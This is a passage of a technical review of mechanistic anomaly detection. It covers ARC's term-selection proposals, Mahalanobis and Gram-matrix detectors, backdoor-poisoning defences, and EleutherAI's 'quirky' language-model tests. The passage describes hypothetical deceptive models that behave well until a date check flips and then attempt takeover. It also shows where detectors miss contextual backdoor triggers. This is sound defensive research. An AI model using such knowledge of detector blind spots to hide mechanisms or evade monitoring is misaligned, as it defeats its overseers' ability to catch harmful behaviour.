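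In a related example, Christiano and colleagues mix a standard Gaussian with a rare large value, chosen to keep the fourth moment at about 100. If one sample in 10,000 takes this value, the value is about 31 and the sixth moment is about 95,500. As the value becomes rarer and larger, the distribution gets closer to a Gaussian in almost every respect, but the sixth cumulant grows without limit.

A mechanism that is rare in the trusted set may not stay rare. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) points out that rare failures can become much more likely when the inputs change. One example is a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

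### Too few terms and too many

If an explanation includes too few terms, ordinary inputs look anomalous. Suppose a neuron's total normally follows the Laplace distribution from the earlier example, with mean 0 and variance 1. The total is then more than 5 away from zero on about 1 in 1,200 inputs. A Gaussian explanation with the same mean and variance puts the probability of this at about 1 in 1.7 million, so a detector based on it would raise far too many false alarms.

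An explanation with too many correlation terms covers the anomaly as well. Leaving tampering out of the trusted set doesn't entirely prevent this. The Alignment Research Center notes that tampering may still have some probability under the distribution the trusted inputs came from, and the best explanation of the model's behaviour would then include it.

ARC proposes considering many partial explanations. The method first sets a small tolerance ε, larger than the total share of the behaviour that bad mechanisms could account for in training. Any part of the full explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set is "plausibly good". For a new input, the method finds the plausibly good part that explains the least of the behaviour on that input, and flags the input if that amount is too small.

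For example, suppose the diamond appears on camera for one of three reasons. In 70 percent of these cases nobody tries to steal it, in 29.95 percent a guard stops a thief, and in 0.05 percent someone has tampered with the camera.

| Tolerance ε | Reasons that can be left out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | none | tampering looks normal |
| 0.1% | tampering | only tampering looks anomalous |
| 30% | either tampering or the guard | the guard looks anomalous too |

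In this simple setting, the method works only if tampering is rarer in training than every ordinary mechanism. In an extreme case ARC gives, a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond on camera and ε is one in a billion, so the algorithm can't distinguish any one of them from tampering. ARC considers such false alarms manageable, because one can choose a smaller ε or have the system act for a more typical mixture of reasons.

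The method also depends on how an explanation is divided into parts. ARC wants choosing parts to resemble picking terms from a sum. If the algorithm could pick individual inputs instead, it could always find a plausibly good part that explained a given anomaly, or one that didn't. The terms of a correlation expansion seem suited to this, but the rare jump is a difficult case. The fourth-order term in the mean activation is −0.016 and the sixth-order term is +0.162, while the jump's true effect is 0.001. When terms cancel like this, there is no well-defined share that each one explains.

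### Rules for choosing terms

No one has compared these ways of choosing terms by testing them on a correlation expansion, but the examples suggest how they would differ. In the rare-jump example, the jump accounts for about 1 percent of the variance of X.

| Rule | Effect in the rare-jump example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| keep all terms up to order two | jumps stand out | published for estimating averages; ARC's starting case for anomaly detection |
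| keep enough terms to explain 99.9% of the trusted variance | the explanation must include the jump, so jumps look normal | published proposal, without a general algorithm |
| keep the terms that are largest on the new input | the explanation includes the jump whenever it occurs | an inference from the example |
| compare a term's share on the trusted set with its share on the new input | jumps stand out | Xu's informal proposal; using a ratio is an inference |

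Choosing correlations by order works for the jump because the ordinary part of X is exactly Gaussian. It fails for the three signs at the start of the report. If Z = XY throughout the trusted set, an input with Z = −XY is abnormal, but every pair of signs on that input looks ordinary. An explanation limited to covariances would not flag it, so using too few terms can miss an anomaly as well as cause false alarms. In 2022 ARC was working on the special case in which tracking covariances accurately predicts how much a model's output varies on its training set.

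If correlations are chosen by their effect on the trusted set, the choice depends heavily on the threshold. The Gaussian part of X accounts for 99.01 percent of the variance, so an explanation can leave out the jump at a threshold of 99 percent but not at 99.9 percent. The measure of effect also matters, because the jump contributes about 1 percent of the variance but all of the fourth cumulant.

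Ranking terms only by their size on the new input defeats the purpose, because the explanation adapts to whatever happened. Comparing the two shares avoids this, but it can amount to a test for rarity. If a mechanism fully causes the behaviour on some inputs and contributes nothing on others, the ratio is one divided by the fraction of trusted cases in which it is the cause. That gives 2,000 for the camera tampering and 3.3 for the guard. A harmless mechanism as rare as the tampering would also score 2,000, so the ratio has to be combined with something like Xu's condition on the separate sensors.

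In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) reach a similar conclusion about a network's weights. Their detector makes small random changes to the weights and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the losses on trusted inputs. They argue that a hidden mechanism must depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect the loss on trusted inputs, since otherwise ordinary testing would probably reveal it.

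Their method gives more weight to changes in directions where the trusted loss is flatter. If the curvature of the trusted loss in some direction is λ, the weight is 1/(βλ + γ), where β and γ are settings of the method. With both set to 1, a direction with λ = 99 has weight 0.01 and a flat one has weight 1. The argument is about directions in parameter space, not cumulants, but it suggests that an explanation built only from what matters most on the trusted set will leave out the places where anomalies would appear. That helps if the aim is to flag whatever the explanation can't account for, but it makes harmless omissions hard to distinguish from harmful ones.

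### New but harmless inputs

Xu accepts that new behaviour will cause false alarms. How much this matters depends on how often conditions change. If new inputs come from the same source as a trusted set of a million inputs, only about one in a million should involve a mechanism missing from the set. People can inspect each flagged case and add it to the trusted set if it is harmless.

This test for anomalies works less well when conditions change. Filan described an AI system that checks the date, behaves well before day 50 and then tries to take over. Xu replied that the explanation of its good behaviour in training would include the check always giving the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the test flags it. But the test would also flag a harmless system the first time it saw a new year.

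Restricting the test to the link between the diamond and the sensors removes some of these false alarms, because the system can then protect the diamond in new ways without triggering an alarm. The restriction doesn't help when the sensors themselves are improved. If someone adds a sixth camera, the old explanation doesn't cover it. Xu suggested using the first five cameras to build a new trusted set that includes the sixth, and changing sensors slowly enough that some always stay the same.

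### Mechanisms that may be too hard to tell apart

All these rules assume that some practical calculation can separate the two mechanisms. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks whether this is always possible. Its closest example to a counterexample is the Fermat test, which checks whether a number n is prime by choosing a random a below n and testing whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a, but so do rare composite numbers such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. They pass for a different reason than primes do, and the test result doesn't distinguish the two reasons.

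Better tests separate these numbers from primes, so this is not a true counterexample. However, there is no obvious way to derive those tests from the Fermat test. Similarly, a network might learn to predict what sensors will show without learning anything that separates a real diamond from tampering. The terms that distinguish the two cases might exist but take too much computation to find.

Christiano roughly guessed that there was a 20 percent chance that some general statement of the form "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished efficiently" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. If no efficient method exists for some network, interpretability research can't produce one either. Other defences would still be possible, such as making it harder to tamper with the sensors than to do the task properly.

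## Tests of anomaly detectors built on low-order statistics

No published detector appears to run a full correlation expansion on a large trained model. The nearest evidence comes from simpler detectors, which estimate statistics such as the means and covariances of a network's activations and flag inputs whose activations deviate from them. Researchers built many of these detectors to find backdoors, which are hidden rules trained into a network so that a trigger in the input produces an output the attacker chose. Backdoors are convenient for testing mechanistic anomaly detection because the researchers know which inputs use the hidden rule.

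### The Mahalanobis distance

The standard detector of this kind keeps orders one and two. Let x be the list of activations on a new input, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance matrix of the activations on trusted inputs. The Mahalanobis distance, in the form that *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) gives, is

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

and the detector flags x if d(x) exceeds a threshold. For a single activation, d is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

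Suppose two neurons have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9 on trusted inputs. Then

d² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²)/0.19.

An input with activations (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1, and one with activations (2, −2) has a distance of 8.9. Each neuron is two standard deviations from its mean in both cases, so a detector that assumed independence would give both inputs a distance of 2.8.

A Gaussian's density is proportional to exp(−d²/2), so ranking inputs by d ranks them by how improbable they would be if the activations were jointly Gaussian. The detector therefore misses whatever a second-order expansion misses. For the three signs X, Y and Z = XY, d² = X² + Y² + Z² = 3 for all eight combinations, including the four that never occur on trusted inputs.

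The result also depends on which variables the detector uses. The camera and pressure plate from the previous section each have a 3 percent chance of a false alarm when the diamond is missing. If the detector uses only their two readings, a pair of false alarms has the same distance as a real diamond. If the detector also uses D, which records whether the diamond is there, the distance is 1 for a real diamond and 11.4 for a pair of false alarms.

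In practice, μ and Σ come from a sample. *Revisiting JBShield* warns that inverting Σ can be unreliable with few trusted inputs, even for a detector with only 15 features. A layer of a language model has thousands of activations, and 300 trusted inputs can show variation in at most 299 directions. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the usual version for classifiers, which fits a mean for each class and one shared covariance matrix, then takes the distance to the nearest mean. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that the lengths of real activation vectors don't vary as the fitted Gaussians imply, which makes detection worse. Rescaling every vector to length 1 improves detection.

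These detectors aren't mechanistic in ARC's sense, because they assume that correlations measured on a sample hold in general. For a network with a known input distribution, cumulant propagation with K = 2 could estimate the same μ and Σ from the weights, replacing sampling error with truncation error. The main gain would be a record of how each covariance arises. Xu's test for anomalies requires this record, and a fitted covariance matrix doesn't contain it.

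### Backdoors in the covariance matrix

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding training images that carry a small mark, such as one changed pixel, and a false label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, showed how to find such images without a set of images known to be clean. For each label, they record a late layer's activations for all the training images with that label and find the direction in which these vary most. Each image's score is its squared distance from the mean along that direction. They remove the images with the highest scores and retrain the network.

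The method works because a difference in means between two groups becomes a covariance when the groups are mixed. If a fraction ε of the images is poisoned and Δ is the difference between the clean and poisoned means, the covariance matrix of the mixture is

(1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

This is the law of total covariance again. The last term adds variance only along Δ, so if it is large enough, the direction of greatest variance is nearly parallel to Δ. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all the poisoned images from the clean ones if |Δ|² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. With ε = 5 percent, this condition requires the means to be at least about 11σ apart.

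The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 250 or 500 marked images added to a class of 5,000. In 9 of the 16 main runs, the method removed every marked image. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but after retraining the backdoor worked on only 2.0 percent of marked test images, down from 74.2 percent. The same method failed on raw pixels, so the separation between marked and unmarked images comes from the network.

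Large natural variation can hide the poisoned direction. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) first estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data by a method that a few poisoned examples can't distort much. It then rescales the activations so that clean data has variance 1 in every direction. Suppose that clean activations have variance 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the poisoned images add 10 to the variance in the second. Rescaling changes the variances from 100 and 11 to 1 and 11, so the poisoned direction now has the larger one.

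*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) later tested SPECTRE on backdoors that an attacker plants while compressing a training set into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean examples in a set of house-number images, but its accuracy never exceeded 50 percent on STL10, another image set.

### Higher powers of pairs

The closest thing to a test of how many orders a detector needs comes from work on Gram matrices. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, wanted to recognize images unlike any a classifier had trained on. In an image network, a neuron is repeated at every position in the image, and the set of copies is a channel. Write aᵢ(s) for the activation of channel i at position s. The Gram matrix of order p has the entries

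Gᵢⱼ = [Σₛ aᵢ(s)ᵖ aⱼ(s)ᵖ]^(1/p).

The sum is over positions within one image, so each image has its own matrix. The detector stores each entry's range over the training images of each class, then adds up how far a new image's entries fall outside those ranges.

Higher orders emphasize the largest activations. If a channel has an activation of 1 at all 100 positions, raising one of them to 3 increases the channel's diagonal entry by 8 percent at order 1 and 186 percent at order 4.

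Sastry and Oore built detectors that each used a single order, up to 10, and were otherwise identical. Detection generally improved as the order increased, then levelled off. Their full method, which combines all the orders, beat earlier detectors, including one based on the Mahalanobis distance, in 15 of 24 comparisons. It did poorly when the new images resembled the training set, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

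Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, adapted the idea to backdoors and varied the highest order included from 1 to 9. The false alarm rate stabilized once they included orders up to 4, while computing time per image rose from 9 to 79 microseconds.

These experiments suggest that second-order statistics leave out useful information. But in these experiments an entry of "order" p is a moment of degree 2p involving at most two channels, not a cumulant of order p, so no choice of p would reveal a change from XY to −XY among the three signs. No published comparison seems to add the joint cumulants of three or more neurons one order at a time while keeping the rest of the detector fixed.

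Ma and colleagues also tested their detector against SCAn, which fits Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix, on identifying which classes of a traffic-sign classifier had a backdoor. When every poisoned image had the same trigger, their detector scored 96.8 percent and SCAn 96.2 percent on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. When the triggers differed between images, their detector scored 91.1 percent and SCAn 36.9 percent. Higher-order statistics may not account for the whole gap, because the new detector also replaces the Gaussian fit with medians and a test that assumes no particular distribution. That change probably matters, since about 60 percent of the features failed a test for normality.

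### "Quirky" language models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran the most direct tests of mechanistic anomaly detection on language models. It fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained the name Bob. In one task, the question was whether a character thinks a city's population is above some number. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so the output alone may not show which method the model used. The trusted set contained easy questions for Alice, and the test set contained hard questions for both characters.

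The usual score for such tests is AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen anomalous input as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update*, an early detector averaged 0.95, but it could have succeeded just by recognizing the name Bob. EleutherAI then used 16 names for each character type and kept the names in the test set out of the trusted set. Scores fell sharply on many tasks, so some of the earlier success probably came from the names. An unfamiliar name produces an unusual pattern of activations, which doesn't by itself mean that the model is answering in a different way.

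Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report average scores for two models with the varied names.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| distance relative to nearby trusted inputs | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| SPECTRE's score, using unlabelled test inputs | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Mahalanobis distance assuming independence, on learned features | not given | 0.729 |
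| Mahalanobis distance after a learned transformation | not given | 0.737 |

The detectors' performance varied widely between tasks. Many were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but on every other task the average over all detectors for Llama was at most 0.53. For three of those tasks, Llama hadn't learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for comparing city populations and judging the sentiment of a text, but the detectors still did about as well as guessing.

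Harmless differences between the trusted and test sets also caused problems for the detectors. In a set of science questions, the answer was "true" for over 99 percent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 percent of the hard ones. As a result, even Alice's answers in the test set differed from those in the trusted set, and the detectors averaged only 0.52 on Mistral.

The last two rows of the table are relevant to how many orders of correlation a detector needs. The independence version ignores all covariances, yet it scored almost as well as the full Mahalanobis distance. The learned transformation, a normalizing flow, can capture structure beyond covariances, but it made no difference. Both comparisons are confounded because the features changed along with the statistics.

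These detectors probably scored similarly because they were all responding to the same shift in the mean. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* found that the distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob explained the Mahalanobis detector's performance very well. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the square of this distance was below 1 percent of the total variance, and that few did badly when it was above 10 percent. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether third-order cumulants would help when the mean hardly shifts.

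One comparison changed only which covariances the detector kept. In the first update, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.871 on Mistral when it used every direction, and 0.796 when it used only those in which the trusted activations vary most. This fits the earlier argument that an explanation built from what matters most on the trusted set leaves out the places where anomalies appear.

The choice of variables sometimes mattered more than the choice of statistics. Johnston and colleagues also estimated how much each attention head (a component that moves information between words) affected the model's answer. Detectors based on these effects were no better overall than those based on activations. But when Mistral had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, the nearby-inputs detector scored 0.957 on the effects and 0.513 on the activations. It could tell Alice from Bob using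 the effects, but missed the difference in the activations.

After the second update, EleutherAI gave the work lower priority. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and tests.

### A comparison from 2026

Keenan and colleagues compared their detector, which measures how losses vary together when the weights change slightly, with the Mahalanobis distance on backdoored language models. The backdoor made a model reply with a hostile phrase. In the simple version, the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. In the contextual version, it was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer.

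| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Loss correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, contextual | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |

The Mahalanobis distance detects triggers well when they are odd strings of characters but barely beats guessing when they are ordinary text. The new detector that succeeds also relies on a second-order statistic, the correlation between two losses, but it varies the weights and holds the inputs fixed. The low order of the statistic therefore can't by itself explain the Mahalanobis detector's failure. The new detector needs far more computation, and it also relies on sampling.

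Keenan and colleagues also tested on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. They averaged 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards stopping the backdoor without rejecting clean images, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. None of the seven was a Mahalanobis or Gram-matrix detector, so this result doesn't help us choose which order of statistics to use.

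They checked their explanation on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute the curvature of the trusted loss in every direction. For clean images, the 208 most sharply curved directions contained 90 percent of the squared gradient of the loss. For backdoored images, it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share.
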